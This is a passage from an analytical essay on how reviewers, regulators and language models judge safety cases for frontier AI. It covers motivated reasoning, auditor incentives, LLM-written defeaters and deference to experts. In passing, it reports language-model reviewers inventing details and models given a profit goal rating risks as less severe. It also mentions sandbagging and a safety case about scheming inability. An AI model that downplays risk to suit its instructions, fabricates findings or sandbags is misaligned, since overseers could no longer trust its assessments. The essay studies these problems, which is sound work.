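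None of the seven claims is that reviewers find more flaws or reach more accurate verdicts. The evidence for the claims was also weak. According to Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, it came entirely from interviews and from a literature with very little systematic testing. Expert consensus is some evidence that a method is useful, but many of these experts had spent years working with the method they were judging.

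Habli, Alexander and Hawkins research safety cases, which gives their criticism more weight. They call the evidence for the value of safety cases weak and say the money might do more good elsewhere, for instance in detailed technical standards that companies must follow. They also question practitioners' approval, because the work of producing safety cases might convince engineers of their value even if they did nothing for safety.

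Interviews with practitioners cannot rule that out. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports in-depth interviews with nine people about the benefits and difficulties of safety cases. The 19 practitioners who had mostly disliked numerical estimates of confidence said in the same interviews that they relied most often on peer review, a search for defeaters or a comparison with a checklist. They complained that these methods meant extra work, came with too little guidance and gave results that were open to interpretation. Researchers can learn from such interviews which methods people will adopt, but not which methods lead to correct decisions.

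Graydon and Holloway observe in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work either, although aviation software has a good safety record. So the lack of evidence for structured arguments is not a reason to prefer such standards.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins outline a kind of study that could settle the question. Some teams would write a structured safety case for a piece of aircraft software, while others would keep a detailed hazard log or produce the documents that an existing aviation standard requires. Researchers would measure how well each team understood the ways its software could fail, and count safety incidents over five years of operation. One plausible result is that a more rigorous argument makes little difference for a familiar system, such as wheel brakes on a piloted aircraft, but reduces incidents for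 a new one, such as an aircraft that taxis by itself. If so, frontier models should be among the systems that benefit most. But the study would be expensive, and few companies would pay to do the same safety work several times. Counting incidents also would not work for catastrophes that nobody expects to see even once.

### Argument maps and taught questions

The best controlled evidence comes from classrooms. Cullen and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, studied a 12-week university seminar in which students used software to draw the structure of arguments in texts, with regular feedback on their drawings. They compared these students with others who did not take the seminar, using two measures:

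- On logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test, the seminar students improved more, by 0.71 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04).
- On final essays, which graders marked without knowing who had taken the seminar, they scored 0.87 standard deviations higher than students from a parallel lecture course (0.26 to 1.48).

These are large effects for a course. The admission test is a particularly useful measure because its questions have right answers and many require students to identify what is wrong with an argument. But Cullen and colleagues did not assign students to the seminar at random, so those who took it may have been more eager to improve. The seminar also gave them weeks of practice and individual feedback, so the drawings may account for only part of the gain. These results are not grounds for expecting a similar gain from simply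 giving a reviewer a diagram that the developer drew.

Two classroom studies tested critical questions more directly. Nussbaum and Edwards (2011) taught critical questions to seventh-grade students discussing current events, and the students made more arguments that weighed or reconciled the two sides. Song and Ferretti (2013) taught college students to ask and answer critical questions while revising their essays. These students wrote better essays, with more counterarguments and rebuttals, than students who learned about argument schemes without the questions or had no special instruction. Both studies partly measured whether students did what they had just been taught, and a person can write more counterarguments without getting better at telling which ones are decisive.

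Recognizing fallacies is closer to a reviewer's task. One chatbot teaches this skill by showing users critical questions about news stories in a game-like conversation. *Critical Questions Generation* reports that users became better overall at identifying fallacious arguments. The result concerns finding flaws in short texts, which the researchers chose because fact-checkers had already examined them.

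It is unclear how much of this carries over to expert reviewers. Safety engineers often have no formal training in logic, so they may have as much to gain as students. The reviewer who knew more about logic in Greenwell and colleagues' study found a greater variety of flaws in the first safety case, though this compares only two people. But experienced reviewers may already ask most of the questions on a list without seeing it.

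The task is also different. A student usually has the whole argument on a page or two, whereas the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes reviewers who have to dig the argument out of the paperwork first and may end up commenting on its presentation instead of its content. A clear diagram could help them more than it helps students. But even the best reader cannot find some of the worst errors in a safety case by reading it. The people who reviewed the Nimrod's safety case, for example, needed to know how often its fuel couplings leaked, which they could not have worked out by logic.

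### Objections written by language models

Language models can now write many critical questions and defeaters, which would save reviewers a lot of work if the results were good. *Critical Questions Generation* compared questions from two models with questions from Walton's templates for 60 arguments in 21 passages from political debates. The templates mostly produced questions about how the premises relate to one another. The models more often produced requests for evidence and for definitions of terms, so the two sources complemented each other.

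Neither the models nor the templates worked well without human help. The models wrote many questions that were irrelevant or did not challenge the argument. People had to correct the wording of 39 percent of the template questions, and they discarded nine arguments because they could not see how the text fitted the scheme earlier annotators had assigned.

The same researchers later built a larger benchmark and used it for a public competition in 2025. Each system wrote three critical questions about a passage, and its score depended on how many were useful by human annotators' standards. A high score shows that a system can write questions people consider useful, but not that the questions improve judgment. Testing that would require giving the questions to readers and checking whether they then judged the arguments more accurately.

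In 2024, Viger and colleagues tried something similar with real safety arguments. They had GPT-4 write defeaters for parts of two assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. One defeater was that the CERN argument relied entirely on a single monitoring system to detect dangerous beam losses, and would fail if that system did. Two reviewers then scored each defeater's description of the problem, where it lay in the argument and why it mattered. Each part got 0 if it was missing or unusable, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable.

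Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, calculated how far the reviewers agreed. They analyzed 75 defeaters for the cruise control and 97 for CERN, which makes 172, although they also give the total as 171. Their measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

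A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | CERN |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where it is wrong | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why it matters | −0.02 | 0.15 |

The lowest figure is for the explanations of why a cruise control defeater mattered. The two reviewers gave the same rating to 42 of the 75 explanations, or 56 percent, when chance alone would have produced about 57 percent. One reviewer gave the top rating to 55 of them and the other to 50, so they agreed that most were good but not on which ones. A developer with time to answer only the best objections would get a different selection from each reviewer.

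Rohlinger and colleagues hoped that software could rate defeaters more consistently. They trained it mainly on defeaters that the two reviewers had rated alike and tested it on those they had rated differently. They report an average accuracy score of 0.84 out of 1 and better agreement than the reviewers had with each other. But no rating can match both reviewers when they disagree, so the score evidently counts a match with either one as correct. The software scored between 0.43 and 0.69 against one reviewer at a time. It also gave nearly everything the top rating, including 47 of the 50 CERN descriptions of what was wrong, so its ratings are consistent but don't help anyone choose between defeaters.

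Rohlinger and colleagues mention a more basic doubt from Graydon. Researchers who use language models to find defeaters have tended to count hazards and equipment failures as defeaters, although the term originally meant a flaw in the reasoning. A list of things that might go wrong with a radar is useful, but engineers already have methods for producing one, and a general request for objections may be a poor substitute for those methods.

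Language models also make it easy to generate generic defeaters that are simple to answer, which inflates the count of defeaters removed. Gohar and colleagues warn about these "confidence-inflating" defeaters.

### Language models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues asked language models to review whole assurance cases. They gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) four published cases, including one for a pump that gives patients painkillers. Each model rated each case on four criteria under three kinds of instructions, and repeated this five times, producing 960 reviews in total.

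On average, the models rated the cases as moderately correct, between 2.5 and 3.75 on a scale from 1 (free of errors) to 5 (full of errors). But they disagreed a lot. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, so one model's rating of a case was almost no help in predicting another's. A developer could have tried several models and published the most favorable verdict.

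The one person who scored all the reviews rated them much more informative when the prompts gave better instructions. With step-by-step guidance and a worked example, DeepSeek-R1's average informativeness score improved from around 3 to between 1.1 and 1.3, where 1 is the best possible. For instance, it flagged that nothing in the pump's safety case supported the claim that the pump would not give too much of the drug. This gap is important but easy to find, because the claim had nothing beneath it in the diagram. All four models sometimes invented details, such as parts of an argument that did not exist.

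Much stronger models have since replaced all four, so these results are a poor guide to what a language model could do for a reviewer at the end of 2026. The bigger limitation is that Yu and colleagues had no answer key, so they could judge whether a review was coherent, informative and useful, but not what share of the real flaws it had found or whether its verdict was right. They knew of a few errors in advance, such as labels repeated within a diagram, and the models sometimes failed to list all of these errors even when told to.

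Researchers could create an answer key by planting more serious errors in some safety cases. They could then run a trial like the one Greenwell and colleagues planned, testing a current model alongside a list of questions and asking reviewers for their verdict and confidence separately. The trial would take weeks rather than the five years needed to count accidents.

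## Motivated acceptance of safety arguments

Motivated acceptance means accepting an argument more readily because one wants its conclusion to be true. A company that has spent heavily on a model has reason to want its safety case to succeed, and its investors, its customers and a government hoping for economic growth may want the same. Skeptics also have preferences, and an expert who has publicly predicted disaster may not welcome a reassuring test result.

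People who accept an argument in this way are usually sincere. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people try to build a justification that would convince a neutral observer, and draw the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. They therefore think they have been objective. Their wishes affect the conclusion through the evidence they look for, how hard they test it and when they stop looking.

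### From a wish to a verdict

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* classes writing a safety case as motivated reasoning, because developers set out to demonstrate that a system is safe rather than to find out impartially whether it is. This can affect even the first step, the search for evidence, including the choice of test tasks. The paper's checklist for developers describes a team that notices its first task was unusually hard, so that even a capable model might fail it, and replaces it with an easier one.

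People examine evidence more critically when it is unwelcome. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, recruited 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. The experimenters swapped the studies' methods for some students, so the same method supported deterrence for some and counted against it for others. Students on both sides thought the study they agreed with was better done and more convincing. Afterwards, they said they held their original views more strongly.

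People also stop checking evidence sooner when they like the result. In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Ditto and Lopez had students test their own saliva for an enzyme deficiency with a strip of paper. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed color. Some students believed an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they had the deficiency. The second group waited about half a minute longer before accepting the result, and about half repeated the test in some way, compared with about a fifth of the first group.

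Selective retesting can mislead people even if they carry out every test honestly. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability that a test misses 30 percent of the time. A team that tests once has a 30 percent chance of false reassurance. Another team blames each alarming result on a faulty test, tries again up to twice more, and stops at the first reassuring result. If the errors are independent, its chance of false reassurance is

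1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.66

A reviewer who sees only the final test will give it too much weight. The developer can prevent this by deciding in advance how many tests to run and reporting all of them.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favor evidence for what one already believes, and it can occur even when people have no reason to want the belief to be true. In an experiment Peter Wason published in 1960, people tried to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, and participants had no reason to prefer one rule to another. Many still thought of a rule such as "numbers that go up by two", tried only sets that fitted it, and announced it with confidence.

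A developer's staff may want a model to be safe for commercial reasons and also expect models of its kind to be harmless. These two problems need different remedies. Replacing the staff with outsiders removes the commercial motive, but the outsiders may share the expectation, so someone would still have to make them look for evidence against it.

### Leveson's objection to safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the safety case format itself invites this bias. She says that people who set out to show that a system is safe will focus on evidence of safety and interpret ambiguous evidence in the system's favor. If asked to show that it is unsafe, the same people would look for different evidence and interpret it differently. Because the bias comes from the assignment, it can affect even an engineer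 who does not care whether the system goes into service.

Leveson's remedy is for the safety team to try to show that the system is unsafe, instead of arguing that it is safe. The designers have already thought of reasons why their system should work, so a safety team that writes those reasons down adds little. Haddon-Cave reached a similar view after the Nimrod inquiry and proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases".

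Defenders of safety cases mostly accept that confirmation bias is a risk. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) call the risk credible, though they reject some other criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that developers only write the case at the end. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recommends that a safety case also address why the system may be unsafe. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance*, a handbook for people who write such cases, has a chapter on avoiding bias.

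*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* replies that a good regulator is the answer. Wilkinson regulated North Sea oil and gas for the UK government in the 1990s and was later the main architect of Australia's offshore safety regulator. According to the review, both countries put so much emphasis on rigorous challenge by the regulator because safety case authors are prone to confirmation bias. Wilkinson agrees with Leveson that it is hard to provide evidence that something is safe, but argues that fixed rules face the same difficulty, since a rulebook implies that companies will be safe if they follow it. Wilkinson also disputes Leveson's statement that offshore oil and other industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates, and finds no source for it.

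Wilkinson helped build the system being criticized and so has a reason to think well of it. Wilkinson's defense may still be right about offshore oil, but it depends on regulators with the skill and standing to challenge a company. Regulators of frontier AI are short of expertise, so for now the defense is much weaker for AI.

Some practitioners deny that confirmation bias is a problem in safety cases. White (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, agrees that authors set out to argue that a system is safe, but points out that they can claim only what the evidence supports. This answer is weaker for AI, because the developer usually chooses the tests that produce the evidence. Another engineer in the same discussion reports that companies make the same case for the same equipment to aviation authorities, which do not use safety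 cases, and sees no sign of systematic bias. This suggests that safety cases are no worse than the alternative, but the comparison would not reveal a bias common to both systems. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, argues instead that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, accepts Leveson's concern but only part of the remedy. Rushby wants reviewers to search systematically for defeaters, for instance by imagining a faulty system that would still pass every check, such as a program that fails only in situations that last longer than any of the tests. But Rushby would keep the positive argument, for three reasons. First, a defeater needs an argument to defeat. Second, the most revealing objections are about how the system is supposed to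 achieve safety, and nobody can raise them until the developer has explained that. Third, no one can tell when a list of objections is complete, whereas a positive argument has to hold together as a whole.

Rushby is right that the positive argument is worth keeping, but an inability argument leaves less for the two sides to disagree about. The best evidence that a model cannot do something is that capable people tried hard to get it to and failed. A developer therefore needs a team that sincerely wants to show the model is dangerous, even if the final document argues that it is safe.

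### People who decide for a living

Students testing their saliva are in a very different position from regulators reading a safety case. Studies of professional decision-makers give mixed results, and the most encouraging results are for judges. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, gave two legal problems to 253 judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. One problem was whether people who left water containers in a desert had broken a law against littering. The experimenters varied whether the water was for illegal immigrants or for construction workers.

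Members of the public divided according to their cultural values and whom the defendants were helping. Judges with different values mostly gave the same answer, as did lawyers, while students were in between. But when asked about the risks of climate change or legal marijuana, the judges divided much as the public did. Their training seems to have protected them only when they were doing legal work. Reviewers of frontier AI have no comparable training or settled body of rules, so they can't be assumed to have the same protection. The judges also had nothing to gain from either answer.

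In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2019) asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret simple figures on the performance of public services. When the figures compared public with private providers, the politicians' existing attitudes biased their interpretations. The researchers expected more evidence to reduce this bias, but it increased it. If the same is true of people deciding whether to release a model, a longer safety case might only give them more material to choose from.

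In *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, Christensen and Moynihan tested another plausible remedy, requiring people to justify their evaluations. Danish politicians who had to do so relied more on their political attitudes and less on the information. The public was less resistant to such remedies. The finding about politicians is a concern for safety cases, which consist of written justification, but the effect may depend on the audience. In a 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability improves judgment mainly when people know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. An executive who justifies a release to colleagues known to want it does not face such an audience.

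Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, studied staff at the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development. They used a puzzle that had become standard in this research. In its original form, the puzzle gives the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

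Of the people who used the skin cream, 75 percent got better, compared with 84 percent of those who did not. The cream can still seem to work if one looks only at the 223 users who got better. Staff were less accurate when the puzzle was about minimum wages instead of skin cream, and their errors were related to their political views, even though their organizations expected them to use evidence impartially. In a further experiment, discussion with colleagues appeared to reduce some of these biases.

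### Wishes or prior beliefs?

The skin cream puzzle is best known from *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017). In that study, 1,111 Americans received the puzzle either in its original form or with the same numbers presented as the effect of a gun ban on crime. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream version but were more politically divided than others on the gun version. The researchers concluded that people use their skill with numbers to escape unwelcome answers, but this claim has not held up well.

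Ballarini and Sloman (2017) failed to replicate the effect. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, nationally representative US sample. These studies count against the claim that numerical skill makes the bias worse, but they leave open whether the bias exists. They remove one reason to fear that the most technically able reviewers of a safety case would be the most biased.

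Much of the apparent bias may be reasonable. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) point out in *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* that the usual experiments compare people who differ in their beliefs as well as their wishes. Someone with good reasons to believe a claim should be suspicious of a study that contradicts it.

Suppose a reader is 90 percent sure that a model is safe and thinks a study of it has a 70 percent chance of being good. Good studies get the right answer 90 percent of the time, and bad ones get it half the time. If the study finds the model safe, the reader should raise the chance that the study is good to 79 percent, but if it finds the model dangerous, the reader should lower that chance to 46 percent. The reader should therefore trust the study much more in the first case, even without wanting either result.

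This could explain why the students in Lord, Ross and Lepper's experiment rated the two studies differently, but it explains less well why they became more certain. In the example, one study of each kind would cancel out and leave the reader 90 percent sure, as before. But the only evidence that the students' views grew stronger is their own reports, which may be inaccurate. Prior beliefs may also explain part of Ditto and Lopez's finding, since most students expect to be healthy and it is sensible to double-check a surprising test result.

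Two experts may both be reasoning well when one rejects a safety case after years of studying failed safety methods and the other accepts it after years of seeing false alarms. To isolate the effect of wanting a particular answer, researchers have to randomly assign people a stake in one answer, so that groups with different stakes start with the same beliefs on average.

### Reviewers who have a client

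In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), participants played auditors who valued a company for either its buyer or its seller, using the same information. Auditors who worked for the seller gave higher valuations. The experimenters then asked for private estimates and paid participants for accuracy, but the bias remained. The participants evidently believed their own valuations, so a promise of honesty would not have corrected the bias.

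The best evidence from real reviewers comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential had to hire and pay auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial in 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

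- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, compared with the 24,000 that plants in the old system typically reported paying.
- Independent engineers repeated 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

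Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The changes made such false reports 80 percent less likely. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using better auditors. The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants improved most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so accurate reports put those plants at the greatest risk.

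The old system already limited audit firms to three consecutive years at a plant and let the regulator bar auditors who filed false reports. These rules achieved little while plants could still choose a lenient auditor. Many audits were priced below the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors probably skipped some of them.

That suggests deliberate falsification more than motivated acceptance. Random checks and bonuses can deter people who know they are misreporting, but Moore and colleagues' participants stayed biased even when they were paid to be accurate. Having someone other than the developer choose the reviewer could help with both problems, because the reviewer would have less reason to lie for the developer or to hope the developer is right.

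AI developers have considerable influence over their reviewers. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), the audited company pays for most outside audits of algorithms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that evaluators sometimes depend on developers for funding as well as access. Evaluators usually work under confidential contracts, so readers often can't check what a reviewer stood to lose by being critical. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside review should counter developers' confirmation bias and conflicting incentives. This is more plausible if the developer does not choose the reviewer.

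*Outsider Oversight* (2022) had already proposed that a regulator choose AI auditors or that a central fund pay them. It also suggested an oversight board that could discipline auditors and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit. Each of the changes in Gujarat has a possible equivalent for frontier AI, but some would be much easier to adopt.

| Change in Gujarat | Possible version for frontier AI | Main difficulty |
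|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A regulator assigns reviewers to developers | Few people are qualified, and they would need a legal right of access |
| Fixed pay from a central pool | Developers pay into a fund that pays reviewers | The fee must cover a thorough review, and nobody has settled what that involves |
| Unannounced rechecks | A second team repeats some tests or reviews part of the case | The team needs the same model version and tools |
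| Pay for accuracy | Reviewers earn more for finding flaws that someone planted | They may learn to find planted flaws and miss real ones |

The first two changes carry over most easily because they do not require anyone to know the right answer. The third works for individual test results but not for the overall verdict, because no instrument measures whether a model is safe enough. Paying for accuracy is hardest to copy for the same reason.

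None of the four changes has had a comparable trial in frontier AI, and nobody knows whether the easy ones would be enough. Duflo and colleagues introduced all four together, so they could not measure the effect of each, although they found some non-experimental evidence that the bonuses helped. They expected the changes to depend on one another. Without rechecks, for example, a plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side. *Frontier AI Auditing* discusses the risks of letting developers pay their auditors but does not yet recommend an alternative.

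Using AI systems as reviewers would not remove the problem, because whoever writes a language model's instructions can bias its judgment, even though the model has no salary to protect. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) gave language models the same evidence with different business goals. Models with a profit goal identified the same risks but rated them less severe, even when the instructions warned that missing a real risk would be costly. Stronger instructions produced larger shifts. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) found more tentative evidence of similar behavior in AI agents, and only in particular settings.

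A developer that asks a model to review its safety case should therefore publish the instructions with the verdict. A regulator could then rerun the review with neutral instructions and with instructions to find fault, and see how much the verdict changes. The regulator should also use a model from a different family than the system under review, because *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* warns that a reviewer built on the same model as that system is likely to share its blind spots.

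## When readers rely on experts instead of the argument

Most people who accept a safety case will not have checked it. Deference means accepting a claim because of who makes it, without assessing the argument. It is often reasonable. Patients defer to doctors, who defer to the people who tested the drug. A minister would lack the time, the training and usually the access to check every step of a frontier safety case, and would probably do it worse than a competent specialist. But deference fails if the specialist is mistaken or has a reason to mislead. It can also fail when several specialists seem to confirm one another but are all repeating one opinion.

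### A novice and two experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other when she has no opinion that she trusts enough to use. John Hardwig, also a philosopher, had described lay trust in experts as blind. Goldman replies that someone who lacks an expert's reasons can still have good reasons to think the expert has them. He lists five sources of such reasons, all of which exist in some form for frontier AI.

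| Goldman's source of evidence | Where to find it for frontier AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments for their own views and against each other's | Safety cases, outside reviews and developers' replies | Developers withhold some of the evidence |
| Agreement from other experts | Reviews, surveys and open letters | Many of the experts are not independent |
| Other experts' assessments of them, including credentials | Degrees, publications and past jobs | No standard license for reviewers of safety cases |
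| Their interests and biases | Employers, shares and funding | Contracts are often confidential |
| Their track records | Past predictions about AI | Few checkable predictions about catastrophes |

A novice usually cannot tell whether an expert's technical premises are true, but she may be able to tell which of two experts is doing better in a debate. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, this is some evidence that the first knows more. A reader who does not know whether fine-tuning would expose sandbagging can still notice that a reviewer raised the question and the developer never replied. Goldman warns against relying on quick, smooth answers, since a well-coached witness can give those too. This warning matters more now that a language model can write a fluent reply to any objection.

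As evidence about experts' interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Unfavorable conclusions appeared in 38 percent of the studies sponsored by nonprofits but only 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may have chosen to fund studies of their more promising drugs. Still, a reader who knew only the sponsor would have good reason to be more careful with the companies' studies.

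Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence about which experts to trust. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can see on the day whether the prediction was right. Estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe can't be tested this way. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe this year at 1 percent and another puts it at 0.01 percent. A year without a catastrophe is only 1.01 times as likely if the second expert is right, so it would take decades of such years to tell which estimate was better. Experts can build a record faster on nearer questions, such as which tests the next model will pass, but being good at those may not make someone good at forecasting disasters.

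Mizrahi is more pessimistic in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, where he argues that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts have much the same biases. This can't be true of every field, since astronomers reliably predict eclipses. The worry is more serious for questions where experts rarely find out that they were wrong, such as whether an unprecedented model is safe.

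### How far an expert's opinion should move a reader

*Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) treats an expert's claim as evidence, much like a test result. The strength of that evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the expert is to make the claim if it is true than if it is false.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model is safe. The reader asks an expert, who says it is safe. This expert is right 80 percent of the time, both for safe models and for unsafe ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the reader's odds that the model is safe rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80 percent. The reader then asks a second, equally accurate expert, who also says the model is safe.

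| How the second expert reached this opinion | Likelihood ratio | Reader's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Judged independently | 4 | 94% |
| Had a 50 percent chance of copying the first expert, and otherwise judged independently | 1.5 | 86% |
| Repeated what the first expert said | 1 | 80% |

The expert who merely repeats the first adds nothing, because she would have said the same thing if the first had been wrong. Goldman proves a more general result. A second opinion counts for something only if

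P(second agrees | first says safe, and it is safe) > P(second agrees | first says safe, and it is not safe)

Even a second expert who follows the first only 40 percent of the time adds no evidence if she is just as likely to do so when the first is wrong as when the first is right. She can add evidence without starting from scratch if she reads the first expert's reasons, looks for objections the first missed, and agrees only after finding that those objections fail. Her agreement then counts because she might have caught a mistake.

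A majority of experts can be wrong to expect readers to defer to them. Suppose ten members of a safety team call a model safe, but nine of them simply trust their team leader, while two outsiders who worked independently call it dangerous. If the leader and the outsiders are each right 80 percent of the time, the reader should be only 20 percent confident that the model is safe, despite the ten-to-two vote.

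Frontier AI safety is a small field, so this problem comes up often. Experts move between the same few companies and review organizations, read one another's drafts and have friends in common. For example, Barrett led the outside review that applied Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 to a Google DeepMind safety case. Barrett and Bloomfield then worked together on the proposal to assess decision-makers' understanding, and that proposal uses the same method. This isn't improper, but readers should not treat the two experts' good opinions of the method as independent.

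Shared data limits how much experts' agreement can show, even when they never speak to each other. If a developer's test results point to the right answer 90 percent of the time, a reader who started at 50 percent confidence and has no other evidence should never get above 90 percent, even if a thousand reviewers interpret those results perfectly. One reviewer who runs a different test could provide more evidence than all of them.

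People seem to discount agreement among experts when told that the experts are connected. In the first experiment in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020), 100 people read that three economists were each certain the stock market would crash within six months. They then learned that all three had studied at the same school and accepted the same economic models. Belief in a crash fell, and it fell further if the school had a reputation for sloppy teaching. In a second experiment, people also adjusted appropriately when they did not know whether the school was good or bad. Readers of a safety review have a harder task because they must find such connections themselves.

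The first economist's forecast also made people trust that economist less, because a crash seemed unlikely, but trust recovered as the others agreed. An insider who is first to warn that a model is dangerous may therefore lose credibility with an audience that thinks the model is safe, and regain it only when someone else independently gives the same warning. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) call the relationship between source and message "bi-directional" in their paper's title, because people use each to judge the other.

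Hahn and colleagues' model also implies that trust matters most when the evidence is strong. Suppose a developer reports its test results faithfully if it is reliable and at random if it is not. A reader who was initially 50 percent confident that the developer's AI model was safe hears that a test found it safe.

| | Developer is 90% likely to be reliable | Developer is 50% likely to be reliable |
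|---|---|---|
| Test is right 90% of the time | 86% | 70% |
| Test is right 60% of the time | 59% | 55% |

A good reputation adds 16 points with the better test but only 4 with the worse one, so a trusted developer cannot make up for a poor test. *The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) applies the same approach to the argument from expert opinion, combining an expert's expertise and trustworthiness in one model. In two experiments, the model's predictions broadly matched people's ratings of how convincing such arguments were.

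### Complexity and credentials

Dual-process theories in psychology hold that people sometimes examine the content of a message and sometimes rely on shortcuts, such as the speaker's prestige. They use shortcuts more when they don't care about the subject or can't follow the message. Even a conscientious reader may be unable to follow a technical safety case.

Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, tested this by showing 54 mock jurors a one-hour video of a trial in which a man claimed that chemicals called PCBs at his work had given him cancer. His expert was either a much-published professor at a prestigious university or a professor with a more modest record. The expert gave the same evidence either in plain words or in jargon such as "hepatomegalocytosis". The company's expert always had impressive credentials and used jargon.

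| Man's expert | Verdicts for him | Average estimate that PCBs caused his illness |
|---|---|---|
| Jargon, high credentials | 91% | 96% |
| Jargon, modest credentials | 64% | 49% |
| Plain words, high credentials | 64% | 53% |
| Plain words, modest credentials | 83% | 70% |

The more prestigious expert did much better than the less prestigious one when they used jargon and slightly worse when they used plain words, though the smaller difference may be chance. The verdicts are weaker evidence than Cooper and colleagues suggest. They report the gap between 91 and 64 percent as highly significant, but those two groups had only 12 and 16 people. If credentials made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 18 percent of the time. The estimates of what caused the illness are better evidence that credentials mattered. The experiment also left out cross-examination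 and discussion among the jurors.

Later experiments found similar effects with other cues. Cooper and Neuhaus's *Hired Gun Effect* (2000) found that mock jurors disbelieved experts who testified often for high fees, mostly when the testimony was complex. The Jury Expert's *Juror Perceptions of Women as Expert Witnesses* (2016) describes a price-fixing case in which mock jurors awarded higher damages after complex testimony if the expert was a man. An expert's sex, unlike perhaps their fees, has no bearing on whether to believe the testimony. *Science, Technology, or Expert Witness* (2016), a study of forensic evidence, has perhaps the most worrying result for safety reviews. The examiner's background and experience consistently affected how strong jurors thought the evidence was, while scientific testing of the examiner's method had a limited effect in online experiments and none in a realistic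 jury simulation.

Real jurors look more careful. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) reviews a study of 50 civil trials in Arizona, where jurors may ask witnesses questions. Jurors asked experts 257 questions. Only 5.8 percent were about credentials or experience, and a third were about causes. Jurors may have had little reason to ask about credentials the lawyers had already covered. Other studies found that judges and juries disagree no more often in complex cases than in simple ones. This is only partly reassuring, because judges may use the same shortcuts.

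In a mock trial by Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), individuals were more likely to side with the expert who had better science if cross-examination had exposed the flaws in the other expert's research. But when groups deliberated, they were more likely to reach the better-supported verdict if the members who already favored it talked more about the experts' credentials and the like. Such talk can help a sound view win, though presumably it could help an unsound one too.

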